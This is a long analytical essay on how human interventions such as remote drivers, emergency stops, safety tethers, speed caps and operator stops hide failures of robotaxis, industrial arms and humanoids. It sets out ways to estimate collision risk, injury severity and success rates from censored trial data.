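A person elsewhere can still help a driverless car, either by advising it while it drives itself (remote assistance) or by steering, braking and accelerating for it (remote driving). Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its staff only advise and that the car can reject their advice, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026). Waymo described one exception, a tool for moving a blocked car out of a traffic lane at up to 2 mph, which it said it had used only in training.

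Five of Tesla's 43 reported robotaxi crashes happened while a remote driver was in control. In July 2025, the monitor aboard a car in Austin couldn't get it to continue, so a remote driver took over, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a remotely driven car hit a construction barrier at 9 mph. The other three crashes involved a tree stump, a parked SUV and a dumpster, with the SUV and dumpster crashes at about 1 mph or less. In four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue before the remote driver took control, according to Motorhead.

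Without a remote driver, those four cars would probably have stayed where they were. The report on the fifth crash doesn't say why a remote driver was needed. When a remote driver moves a car without crashing, NHTSA gets no crash report, and there is often no public sign that the car had a problem. In two of the five cases, Tesla didn't mark a remote operator in the relevant field, so an analyst would have to read the narrative to learn that a person was driving.

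Company statements can be hard to compare with such reports. In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief said the incidents in its unsupervised miles involved others hitting stationary robotaxis, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. The collision with the tree stump happened in Houston that May, but Tesla may have left it out because a person was driving at the time.

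The earlier rule for takeovers also applies to remote help, with q as the share of remote interventions that prevented harm. Suppose a fleet asks for help once every 1,000 miles, and one request in 2,000 would otherwise have ended in an injury crash. Remote staff would then prevent 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, which is substantial compared with Waymo's observed rate of 0.71. The real q may be much lower, because a car that asks for advice has often already stopped. For stoppages, q may be close to 1, so remote assistance probably hides many more stuck cars than collisions. Tesla doesn't publish how often its remote staff intervene, and federal crash reports don't include interventions that end without a crash.

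Remote assistants can also cause failures. According to HeadTopics, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus in January 2026, then drove past it after a remote assistant mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. Someone in the driver's seat would have had a better view of the bus. Passing the bus was a violation, and without remote assistance the car might have stayed where it was.

Driverless cars also share remote assistants. A fleet of 500 cars with safety drivers has 500 people ready to act, but without them, a power cut can leave hundreds of cars needing remote help at once. California now requires companies to explain how they decide how many remote assistants should be available. A low number of stoppages on ordinary days doesn't show that a company has enough assistants for when many cars need help together.

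### Restricted areas and fleet pauses

A driverless fleet can't fail on roads it doesn't use. After the flood in San Antonio, Waymo sensibly removed roads with a high risk of flooding from its service areas, but a lower rate of flood incidents afterwards would not show that the software could now handle deep water. California's new rules have a similar effect at emergency scenes. Officials can electronically close an area to robotaxis, and companies must tell their cars to leave within two minutes. Fewer cars will get in the way of fire crews, but the public will learn less about how a car behaves when it meets a crew without warning.

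Restricting where robotaxis drive limits their exposure to situations in which they might fail. Pausing a fleet causes informative censoring, because the company or regulator stops the cars just when failures are frequent. Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones 13 times in five weeks, a rate of about 135 times a year. A fleet that stopped using freeways after those five weeks would record only 13 entries that year. Dividing 13 by the year's mileage on all roads would make the problem look much smaller than it was.

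Dividing by the freeway miles before the pause is better, but it can overstate the failure rate, because companies tend to pause after an unusually bad run, and some of that run may be bad luck. With mileage by road type and the dates of each restriction, an analyst could at least identify the miles on which a given failure was possible. But Waymo publishes totals by city, and Tesla publishes a single figure for the whole fleet.

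## Emergency stops, cages and tethers

A safety driver who takes over can steer the car out of danger. Few industrial arms or walking robots have anyone who could intervene in time, so factories and laboratories rely on stop buttons, sensors, fences and safety lines. These measures also censor failures, and a stop can itself cause a new failure.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop.

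| Category | What happens | Allowed for an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once, and the machine coasts or its brakes stop it | Yes |
| 1 | The control system brings the machine to a halt, then cuts the power | Yes |
| 2 | The control system brings the machine to a halt and leaves the power on | No |

According to the online guide *Stop Categories*, IEC 60204-1 and ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, rule out category 2 for emergencies because a machine that still has power could start moving again. The categories may appear under other names in a motor drive's log. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches "STO" (safe torque off) to category 0 and "SS1-t" to category 1.

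The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes the emergency stop as a backup, for use only in an emergency, but people also press it to clear a jam or go to lunch. ISO (2025) issued new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. They add a "normal stop", which should halt the robot without dropping its load. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, says the normal stop is also meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

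Older counts of emergency stops therefore probably include many routine stops, much as a count of all disengagements includes planned ones. If a factory installs robots with a normal stop and its emergency stops fall by half, the new robots may be no safer than the old ones.

### Protective stops and cages

Three kinds of sensor commonly trigger a protective stop. A light curtain is a row of infrared beams across an opening, and it stops the machine when something breaks a beam. A laser scanner sweeps the floor around the robot and stops it when someone enters a set zone. Contact sensing detects a touch through a pressure-sensitive skin or an unexpected load on the motors. Contact sensing leaves the most informative record because the contact has already begun when the stop is triggered.

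The size of a scanner's zone depends on how quickly the robot can stop. If a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second and it needs half a second to stop, the scanner has to react when they are at least 0.8 metres away, plus the distance the arm travels in that time. A robot that stops more slowly needs a larger zone, and more people will walk into it. Two factories could therefore have very different numbers of protective stops even if their robots make the same mistakes.

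Factories often log these stops as downtime, so twenty 30-second stops appear as ten minutes of lost production. A stop caused by a worker taking a short cut can look the same in the log as one caused by an arm swinging towards someone's head.

An automatic stop has a fixed threshold, so its censoring is more regular than a safety driver's. Engineers know which events it interrupts and can compare one month with the next as long as nobody has changed the threshold. But it can also hide more, because a human operator sometimes reacts late, and those cases show what the robot does next. If a scanner always stops the arm when someone is 1.2 metres away, nobody sees how the arm behaves at half a metre, and weighting can't make up for the missing data.

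A cage keeps people out of the robot's reach but lets a dangerous movement finish. When an arm swings wide through an empty cell, it hurts nobody, and the swing may go unrecorded unless the arm breaks something or the controller reports a position error.

If the controller does report such errors, engineers can roughly estimate the risk. Suppose the arm swings wide ten times in 1,000 hours, and without the fence someone would be in its path 5% of the time. That would mean one contact every 2,000 hours. The estimate assumes that the swings are unrelated to where people are. People tend to approach a robot when it has jammed or is behaving oddly, so contact could be more frequent.

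### Failures that the stop causes

An arm on a fixed base can lose power safely if its brakes hold. *Stop Categories* warns that a vertical axis may collapse without power unless it has a mechanical brake or similar device. A gripper that holds its load by suction or an electromagnet may drop it when it loses power.

A two-legged robot stays up only while its motors work. If its joints offered no resistance, its hips would fall 0.8 metres to the floor in about 0.4 seconds, hitting it at 4 metres per second. Joint friction makes a real fall slower. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a humanoid regained its balance after half a second without motor torque, but an emergency stop doesn't restore power.

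A category 1 stop could let the robot sit down before it loses power, but the robot would keep moving for a second or two near whoever pressed the button. Keeping the motors on so the robot can stand still is often the best way to prevent a fall, but that is a category 2 stop, which the standards don't allow for emergencies.

The danger of stopping a car depends on where it stops. The Waymo cars that stalled in San Francisco at traffic lights that were out didn't hit anyone by stopping, but they blocked the road.

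Protections can also cause failures. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) describes 33 timed runs by a NASA humanoid on tasks for dealing with homemade bombs. The robot completed 19 runs, fell in ten, and got stuck while walking in four. In some of the stuck runs, it could find no safe steps out of a tight space. In others, its walking controller paused and never resumed, partly because the safety hoist was dragging on the robot. The pause is a safety feature meant to prevent falls. If the protections caused all four stuck runs, the robot's own failure rate was 30% instead of 42%. Without the pause, though, some of those runs might have ended in falls.

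To attribute harm from a stop, engineers first need to ask whether the stop will still be there when the robot is in use. If a driverless car's own software halts it in a live lane, the blocked lane is the car's failure. If a handler cuts a humanoid's power during a test and no handler will be present later, the fall belongs to the test. The engineers should then replace it with an estimate of what the robot would have done:

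falls without the handler = recorded falls − falls caused by stops + (stops × q)

Here q is the share of stops in which the robot would have fallen without the stop. Suppose a humanoid falls 60 times in 1,000 trials, and 40 of those falls happened because a handler cut the power. If q is 25%, the robot would have fallen 30 times without the handler, which is the 20 other falls plus 10 of the 40. Counting every fall gives 60, and excluding the falls caused by power cuts gives 20.

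### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a robot competition after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Robots had to do jobs a disaster might require, such as opening doors, turning valves and crossing rubble. DARPA (2013) says 16 teams took part in the competition's Trials in December 2013. The robots wore safety harnesses on every task, according to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

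*Don't be fooled by robots falling down at Darpa Robotics Challenge*, a blog post, notes that the Trials produced few good videos of falls because tethers caught the robots. A robot lost a bonus point if someone had to help it physically, so the scores contain some evidence of trouble. But they don't show what would have happened to a robot if its tether hadn't caught it.

The programme's manager said that "the cords are cut" for the Finals in June 2015 (DARPA, 2015). *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018) reports 14 falls in official runs on the first day and 12 on the second. The 23 teams had two runs each, so there was more than one fall for every two runs. The share of runs with a fall was lower, because some robots fell several times.

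The falls also showed how badly a robot could be damaged. One leaked hydraulic fluid and another was carried off on a stretcher, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*. Only one robot, Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, got up and continued without help.

In 2014, DARPA announced that it planned to go further and forbid people to help a fallen robot. The final rules instead let a team reset its robot after a delay of at least ten minutes. Some consequences of falling therefore remained hidden in the Finals, because a robot could still score points after people had lifted it off the ground.

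The Trials and the Finals differed in more than the tether. In the Finals, the robots ran on batteries, at times had only a very slow data link to their operators, and had one hour for the whole course. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues found in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that each of the top six teams made a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Some of the 26 falls therefore resulted from human mistakes under pressure, and nobody can work out from these two events how many falls the tethers had hidden.

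Tethers can also distort comparisons between designs. An evaluation in Spenko and colleagues' book separates robots that stay upright without balancing, such as those on wheels or four legs, from robots that must balance.

| Falls per attempt | Stable robots | Balancing robots |
|---|---|---|
| Moving around | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| Using their hands | 0% | 6.7% |

Putting every robot on a safety line would have prevented the damage and long resets that were the balancing robots' main disadvantage. The lower row also shows that a robot can push itself over while standing still and using a drill.

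### Freezing before a fall

Atkeson and colleagues' own two-legged robot had an automatic stop and completed both runs without falling. The stop used a version of the capture point, which is roughly the spot where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest:

capture point = position of centre of mass + speed × √(height of centre of mass / g)

Here g is the acceleration of gravity. If the centre of mass is one metre up and moving forwards at 0.3 metres per second, the capture point is about ten centimetres ahead of it. So the robot may be about to fall even while its centre of mass is still over its feet. The team's version also accounted for outside forces, such as a wall pushing back. When this corrected point moved too far towards the edge of the feet, the robot froze with its motors on, and a remote operator took over.

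The choice of warning signal affected what the stop would censor. Atkeson and colleagues found that a warning based on the centre of mass alone usually came too late, while one based on the pressure under the feet gave too many false alarms. Late warnings would have let more falls into the record, and false alarms would have added stops that prevented no fall.

In a rehearsal, the robot got caught while sidestepping through a door because the protective cage around its head pressed against the frame. The software detected the unexpected force and kept both feet on the ground. Atkeson and colleagues believe this detector saved the robot from several falls in practice and competition. They are probably right, since the measurements show the robot tipping, but it froze each time before anyone could be sure it would have fallen.

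Search-and-rescue trials allow a closer comparison, because the same kind of mission ran with and without human help. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson and colleagues, 2022) covers 16 real-world missions. Nearly all of the higher-risk events happened when the robots were fully autonomous and operators could not step in. In the other missions, operators nudged robots towards safer paths and prevented some errors. The paper also acknowledges that robots may have entered dangerous places without anyone noticing, so even the missions with operators may have had more close calls than were recorded.

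### Humanoid races with handlers

Beijing has held a half-marathon for humanoid robots in each of the last two years. In 2025, operators had to guide the robots throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). Only six teams finished, the fastest in 2 hours 40 minutes.

In April 2026, 105 teams took part and about 40% of the robots navigated on their own. The official winner, an autonomous robot made by the phone company Honor, finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds. Help from handlers can't explain much of this very large improvement.

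The finishing times are much weaker evidence of reliability. The Straits Times' *Droids ran a half-marathon this weekend in record time* (2026) reports that some robots tripped over kerbs, overheated or followed a passing buggy off the course, and that people had to rescue them. A remote-controlled Honor robot hit a barricade less than 200 metres from the end. People helped it up, and it crossed the line in 48 minutes 19 seconds. The organisers multiplied this time by 1.2 because the robot was remote-controlled, which makes it about 58 minutes, but they made no allowance in that adjustment for the rescue, without which the robot might not have finished.

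According to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026), the autonomous robots could also get help from their teams, who could pick them up after a crash. "Autonomous" here means that a robot found its own way, but people may still have intervened. The article also reads as though the winner was the robot that hit the barricade. Honor had entered several robots of the same model, so a useful record has to identify each machine.

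Teams could change batteries at set stations. If a race also lets a team send in a fresh robot after a breakdown, the finishing time combines the runs of two robots, and neither has shown it can run 21 kilometres. Organisers of future races could publish the number of falls, rescues and replacements beside each finishing time, along with the distance each robot covered before someone first touched it.

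### What a stop log should hold

A bare count of stops can't separate a passer-by from a near miss. The table shows a fuller entry for an imaginary factory arm.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Scanner, person inside the 1.2-metre zone |
| Robot's state | Carrying a 4 kg part, no faults, software version 3.1 |
| Planned movement | Turn away towards a rack after another 0.2 metres |
| Speed | Arm and person each moving at 1 metre per second, towards each other |
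| Distance to the person | 1.2 metres at the trigger, 0.55 metres when the arm stopped |
| Effect of the stop | Category 1, took 0.4 seconds, part still in the gripper |
| Likely outcome without the stop | Contact unlikely, about 2% |

The arm was due to turn away 0.2 seconds after the stop, when the person would still have been 0.8 metres from it. From the speeds and distances alone, this looks like a close call, because the arm and the person would have met in 0.6 seconds. Engineers need the planned movement to know that the arm would have turned, and the controller usually has it at the moment of the stop. If a sensor fault had sent the arm off its planned path, the situation would have been much more dangerous at the same speeds and distances.

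For a walking robot, the log should also include its balance just before the stop and the pull on the safety line. A line carrying 20% of the robot's weight helps it walk, so even the steps before the stop are poor evidence of how it would walk without the line.

Someone other than the person who pressed the emergency stop should judge what would likely have happened without it. They should also record any harm the stop caused separately from the harm it may have prevented, because one stop can both cause a dropped part and prevent an injury. To calculate a rate, engineers also need the hours the robot worked and how long people were nearby.

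## What tests at limited speed and force can show about severity

Developers often test robots at a lower speed, or with less force, than the robots will use at work. These limits can make a collision less severe or prevent it. To estimate what would have happened at full speed, engineers need to know how force, energy and stopping distance change with speed.

According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires a function that limits an industrial robot's speed to 250 millimetres per second. Where people and robots share a space without a fence, integrators (the companies that install robots) often use power and force limiting, with separate limits for each part of the human body. Cars and mobile robots have no single equivalent, but developers commonly start them at low speed and raise it later.

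### How force and energy grow with speed

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One is the robot's effective mass, or how heavy the robot feels at the point of contact. The other is the effective mass of the body part, and the spring represents the soft tissue. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the peak force in three steps.

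1. The robot arrives at speed v. As the tissue compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until they move together, at a speed fixed by the conservation of momentum.
2. By then, the two masses have lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv². Here μ is the reduced mass, the product of the two masses divided by their sum.
3. The tissue has stored this energy. A spring of stiffness k that pushes with force F stores F²/2k, so the two expressions are equal.

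This gives

peak force = v × √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the ISO/TS 15066 figures for the human body, including an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre for the chest. If a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg hits a worker's chest, the reduced mass of the robot and chest is therefore 8 kg.

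| Speed | Energy stored in the chest | Peak force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.25 J | 112 N |
| 1.5 m/s | 9 J | 671 N |

The speed in the second row is six times as high, so the force is six times as high and the energy 36 times. The specification allows 140 N on the chest for sustained contact and twice that for contacts shorter than half a second. The slow robot stays within both limits, but the fast one's 671 N is 2.4 times the higher limit. These limits are based on when people begin to feel pain, largely from a study of 100 healthy adults. A blow of 671 N would probably hurt, but the comparison doesn't give the chance of a broken rib.

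Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits passed unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025. ISO labels this annex "informative", so anyone who claims to follow the standard must limit contact, but the particular numbers are guidance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the integration of the old specification as normative, meaning that it is part of what the standard requires. The standard also covers only workplaces where everyone allowed near the robot is a working adult, so a robot that meets the limits may still be too forceful for a child in a shop.

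### Checks against measured impacts

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that force rises in proportion to speed. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a robot hit a pendulum at 400 and 600 millimetres per second, and the pendulum swung by 10.3 and 16.1 degrees. Calculated from those angles, the pendulum's initial speed was about 56% higher after the faster impact, close to the 50% that the spring model predicts. The researchers also measured 60 impacts with a force gauge, but all at 400 millimetres per second, so those measurements can't show how force changes with speed.

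The formula can still predict the wrong force. In *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) ran four commercial robot arms into a measuring device that stood in for a hand pinned against a surface. They chose speeds at which the formula predicted no more than 280 N, the limit for brief contact with the hand. The eight measured forces ranged from 228 to 427 N, and five were over the limit.

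One possible source of error is the robot's effective mass, which ISO/TS 15066 estimates as half the mass of the moving parts, plus the load. For an arm made by Franka Emika, this gave 5.5 kg, whereas a calculation from the arm's full dynamics gave 2.9 kg. The lower figure permits a higher speed, and at that speed the force reached 413 N. Using the more accurate mass therefore made the force prediction worse, so there must be another source of error. Kirschner and colleagues point out that the force also depends on how quickly the arm senses contact and brakes, which the formula leaves out.

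They also conclude that the formula greatly overstates forces on a person's back. But the speeds they list for the tests on a pinned back are less than half what the formula allows with their constants. At the listed speeds, the formula predicts about 175 N, and seven of the eight measured forces were higher. If the listed speeds are right, the formula understated the force on the back as well.

### Contacts that a slow robot avoids

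The formula can scale up a contact only if the contact happened. Suppose a mobile robot takes 0.5 seconds to react to a person and then brakes at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is

0.5 × speed + speed² / (2 × 2)

Suppose someone steps in front of it, half a metre away, and stands still. The last column uses the chest figures from the earlier example.

| Robot's speed | Stopping distance | Speed at impact | Peak force |
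|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.14 m | No contact | None |
| 0.7 m/s | 0.47 m | No contact | None |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.49 m/s | 219 N |
| 1 m/s | 0.75 m | 1 m/s | 447 N |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.31 m | 1.5 m/s | 671 N |

An engineer who tested this robot only at 0.7 m/s and below would record no contact, and so would have no measured force from which to estimate the force at higher speeds. At 1 m/s and above, the robot reaches the person before it starts to brake.

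A speed cap can also increase the number of encounters. A delivery robot moving at a sixth of its normal speed takes six times as long to cross a lobby, so more people will walk in front of it on each trip. The measured rate of encounters per delivery would then be higher than in normal operation, even though the measured rate of contacts might be lower.

Force caps hide damage in a similar way. If an arm pulls weakly on a locked drawer, the drawer stays shut and the log records a failed task. At full strength, the arm might have torn off the handle.

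### Where scaling up fails

Scaling up from a slow contact assumes the same kind of collision at a higher speed. One common exception is clamping, when a wall or table behind the person stops the body part from moving away. The formula then treats the person's effective mass as infinite, so the reduced mass equals the robot's effective mass. The table compares free and clamped contact for the 10 kg robot at the 250 millimetre cap.

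| Body part | Limit for sustained contact | Peak force, free | Peak force, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 112 N | 125 N |
| Hand | 140 N | 52 N | 217 N |
| Face | 65 N | 120 N | 217 N |

Clamping barely changes the force on the chest, which is already heavy, but it quadruples the force on a hand. A test in which the robot knocks people's hands aside is therefore poor evidence of what it would do to a hand resting on a workbench. ISO/TS 15066 is ambiguous about brief contacts with a clamped hand. Kirschner and colleagues calculated that one reading allows a Universal Robots arm to move at 1.25 m/s, while another allows only 0.28 m/s.

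Sensing delay makes clamping more dangerous at high speed, because the robot travels farther before it reacts and may crush a hand that isn't free to move with it. In the chest example, the force peaks about 28 milliseconds after contact at any speed, because a mass on a spring oscillates with a fixed period. A robot that needs 100 milliseconds to detect a collision can't reduce that first peak. If nothing slowed it down during the delay, it would also travel 2.5 centimetres at 0.25 m/s and 15 centimetres at 1.5 m/s.

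Fast robots can also tip over in ways that slow ones don't. A mobile robot whose centre of mass is 0.8 metres up and 0.2 metres behind its front wheels starts to tip forwards if it brakes at more than about 2.5 m/s². Stopping within 0.3 metres requires braking at 0.1 m/s² from a speed of 0.25 m/s, but at 3.75 m/s² from 1.5 m/s. Slow tests would therefore not bring the robot near its tipping point, however many were run.

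A robot can also injure people by knocking them over. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) ran a service robot into crash-test dummies at 3.1 m/s. They estimated a 50% risk of serious chest injury for a child and a 33% risk of a broken shin for an adult. Both were also at risk of severe head injuries from hitting the ground. A head that drops 1.5 metres lands at about 5.4 m/s, regardless of how fast the robot was moving. The harm from a fall therefore depends mostly on whether the robot knocks the person over, and a test too slow to do that will not measure that harm.

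Control software can add another problem, because an arm that settles gently against a shoulder at low speed might bounce or keep pushing at a higher speed. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) criticises the specification for limiting collision energy without any analysis of whether the robot stays stable during contact. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), one of the two arms tested kept oscillating for some time after it hit the measuring device, but the spring formula covers only the first peak.

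The same 2023 paper includes the criticism that the specification treats collisions as completely inelastic, with no rebound, when most are between inelastic and elastic. But Zanella and colleagues show that the tissue reaches its greatest compression before any rebound begins, so the peak force is the same with or without rebound.

### Injury curves

Even a correct prediction of force or energy doesn't give the severity directly, because the risk of injury can rise much faster than either. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues studied sharp objects of the kind a robot might carry in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024). They mounted pig feet, which resemble human hands, on one pendulum and struck them with another that had an effective mass of 3 to 9 kg. They ran 720 free impacts using a wedge, a thin sheet and a pointed corner. The results below are for the heavier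 of two simulated human arms.

| Speeds included | Skin cuts, wedge | Skin cuts, sheet | Skin cuts, corner | Tendon or bone injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 m/s | 32% | 40% | 63% | 3% to 5% |
| Up to 1 m/s | 8% | 6% | 32% | None |
| Up to 0.5 m/s | None | None | 17% | None |

If the researchers had stopped at 1 m/s, they would have found no tendon or bone injuries and had no basis for estimating the risk at 2 m/s. The limits for free impacts also don't apply to clamped ones. In the group's earlier tests on clamped specimens, speeds of 0.25 m/s and above easily caused cuts, so a robot holding something sharp can injure a trapped hand even at the usual speed cap. Pig skin differs from human skin, and the researchers describe the work as exploratory, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the risk for people.

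A pedestrian's risk of death rises just as steeply across common city speeds. *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, a study from Toronto, cites survival rates of 90% for people hit at 30 km/h, 50% at 40 to 45 km/h and less than 20% at 50 km/h. On these figures, the risk of death is more than eight times as high at 50 km/h as at 30, although the car has only 2.8 times as much kinetic energy.

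Published curves also differ. The Toronto study cites a meta-analysis that puts the risk of death at 30 km/h at 5%, half of what the first set of figures implies. Schmucker, Beirau and colleagues (2010), in *Real-world car-to-pedestrian-crash data from an urban centre*, followed 37 pedestrians hit at an average of 49.5 km/h, of whom 24% died. With so few people, the true share could be from about 12% to 41%, but even 41% is far below the 80% or more that the first set gives for 50 km/h. The speeds varied widely, which explains some of the difference. A developer who converts test speeds into expected deaths should therefore report results from more than one curve.

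The position of the body can matter as much as the speed. Koh, Hitosugi and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Influencing Fatalities or Severe Injuries to Pedestrians Lying on the Road*, analysed 2,452 collisions in Japan, in which about a third of the pedestrians died. The odds of death were about 32 times as high at 10 to 20 km/h as in the slowest collisions. An injury curve for standing pedestrians would class most such speeds as fairly safe. A robotaxi that pulls over after a collision, as a Cruise car did in San Francisco, moves slowly but may have someone underneath it.

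### Ways to test at higher speeds

The most natural remedy is to raise the speed in steps. Before each step, engineers predict the stopping distance and the contact force from the earlier results, then measure both. A wrong prediction is a warning that something has changed, such as the robot starting to tip. The steps have to be small. The mobile robot in the stopping example, for instance, goes from no contact at 0.7 m/s to an unbraked collision at 1 m/s, so a test that jumped from one speed to the other would give no warning. Volunteers can take part only in the early steps, since the force calculated from the formula reaches the 280 N limit for brief chest contact at about 0.63 m/s. The standards allow for intermediate steps. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article by the US standards institute ANSI, the standard has separate requirements for manual work at reduced speed, manual work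 at high speed and automatic operation.

At higher speeds, engineers can run the robot in an empty space or against dummies. An empty space is enough to measure stopping distances and to find out whether the robot tips or becomes unstable. Dummies also let engineers measure the force of a contact, but they don't flinch or step back, and their instruments have limits. Kirschner and colleagues expected forces above the 500 N that their device could handle at the highest speeds that ISO/TS 15066 might permit, so they never ran their robot arms into the pinned hand at those speeds, which censored the most severe contacts.

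Such measurements also take time. In the 2022 tests, finding an acceptable speed took about 0.87 hours for one body part and one arm position. Testing two body parts in three arm positions would take more than five hours, and a factory would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the robot's task.

A calibrated simulation can reduce the number of measurements. The 2020 force map uses a model fitted to 934 measurements to predict force from the arm's speed, its height and its distance from the base. At one typical position, the two arms stayed within the force limit only up to 0.16 and 0.20 m/s, which is slower than the usual cap. Calibration needs at least three speeds, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points whether or not the relationship is linear. The model is valid only for the settings used in the measurements. In that study, different safety settings on the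 same robot produced different forces.

The easiest option is to claim only what the tests covered. A developer might report that a robot injured nobody in 1,000 hours near adult workers, at up to 0.25 m/s and with a particular gripper. The claim no longer applies if a customer raises the speed, and may not apply if the customer changes the gripper. According to Zanella and colleagues, the permitted speed is proportional to the area of contact, so a gripper with half the contact area has to move at half the speed.

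For a robot that will work at 1.5 m/s, a restricted claim isn't enough. The developer needs full-speed runs in empty space and then against dummies, with a simulation to cover the positions nobody measured. Slow tests around people are still useful for measuring how often someone gets in the robot's way, which can't be measured with dummies or in an empty room. That figure may change at full speed, since people may keep further away from a faster robot.

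## Counting a stopped trial as failure, success or censored

Laboratories usually report a robot's performance on a task as a success rate, so they have to decide how to score a trial that an operator stops. Suppose a robot arm tries 50 times to put a mug on a shelf. It succeeds 35 times without help and fails five times, and the operator stops the other ten trials. In eight of those ten, the arm finishes the job after the operator helps it.

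| Rule for a stopped trial | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| Count it as a success if the arm finished with help | 43 of 50 | 86% | 74% to 93% |
| Leave it out | 35 of 40 | 87.5% | 74% to 95% |
| Treat it as censored | 35 to 45 of 50 | 70% to 90% | 56% to 96% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, a standard choice for small samples. In the last row, the success rate is 70% if all ten stopped trials would have failed without the operator, and 90% if all ten would have succeeded. More trials with the same share of stops would not close this gap, as with the earlier bounds on collisions per mile.

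If stopped trials are left out, a quicker operator could raise the measured success rate. Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 35 of 50 trials, fails in five and is stopped in ten. Leaving out the stopped trials gives a success rate of 35 out of 40, or 87.5%. If the operator had also stopped the five failing trials just before they failed, the rate would be 35 out of 35, or 100%. Counting stops as failures would give 70% in both cases.

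The choice of rule can also change which of two policies looks better. Suppose a second policy controls the same arm for another 50 trials. It succeeds 38 times without help and fails ten times. The operator stops the other two trials, and the arm finishes one of them with help.

| Rule for a stopped trial | First policy | Second policy | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 70% | 76% | Second |
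| Success if finished with help | 86% | 78% | First |
| Left out | 87.5% | 79% | First |
| Censored | 70% to 90% | 76% to 80% | Can't tell |

With 50 trials per policy, chance could easily produce any of these differences. But if the proportions held over 500 trials per policy, the second policy would be significantly better under the first rule, and the first policy under the next two.

### What clinical trials do

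Drug trials have a similar problem when a patient testing a new painkiller needs a second drug, called rescue medication, because nobody can then see how well the new one would have worked alone. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), internationally agreed guidance published by the US drug regulator, the FDA, calls taking the second drug an intercurrent event. Such events happen after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. The guidance describes five strategies for handling them, which suit different questions.

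| Strategy | In the painkiller trial | Question about a robot | Answer for the first policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's final result, with or without the second drug | Does it work with a supervisor? | 86% |
| Composite variable | Count needing the second drug as a failure | How often does it finish without anyone stepping in? | 70% |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result if the second drug had not been available | Does it work alone? | 70% to 90% |
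| While on treatment | Use only the results before the second drug | How well does it do until someone steps in? | Needs a record of progress over time |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not need the second drug under either treatment | Which policy is better on trials where neither would need help? | Needs both policies' results from the same starting positions |

The composite and hypothetical strategies are easy to confuse. The arm finished 70% of its trials without anyone stepping in, but a less cautious operator might have let it finish more. The FDA warns that even the phrase "if the patient does not take additional medication" is ambiguous, because the drug might be unavailable or the patient might not need it. A robot's "success rate without intervention" could likewise mean the rate with no operator in the room or the 87.5% from trials in which the operator did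 not step in.

Leaving out stopped trials is not one of the five strategies. It resembles the principal stratum strategy, but that strategy includes only trials that would need no help under either policy. Suppose the first policy's ten stops all came when the mug started near the edge of the table. Leaving them out would remove the hardest starting positions from the first policy's score but not from the second's. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake in medicine. Researchers who want to know what would happen if every patient followed the treatment plan often analyse only the patients who did, and those patients may have been healthier to begin with.

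Hernán and colleagues also criticise the framework. They argue that nobody can identify the patients in a principal stratum, and that "while on treatment" describes what to do with the data rather than what to estimate. They object to hypothetical scenarios that could never happen in practice, such as withholding rescue medication.

Some of these objections are weaker for robots. A simulator can run two policies from identical starting states with the same automatic stop, which directly shows the trials where neither policy would need help. A company can also run a robot without an operator, so it makes sense to ask whether the robot works alone, even though supervised trials can't show this.

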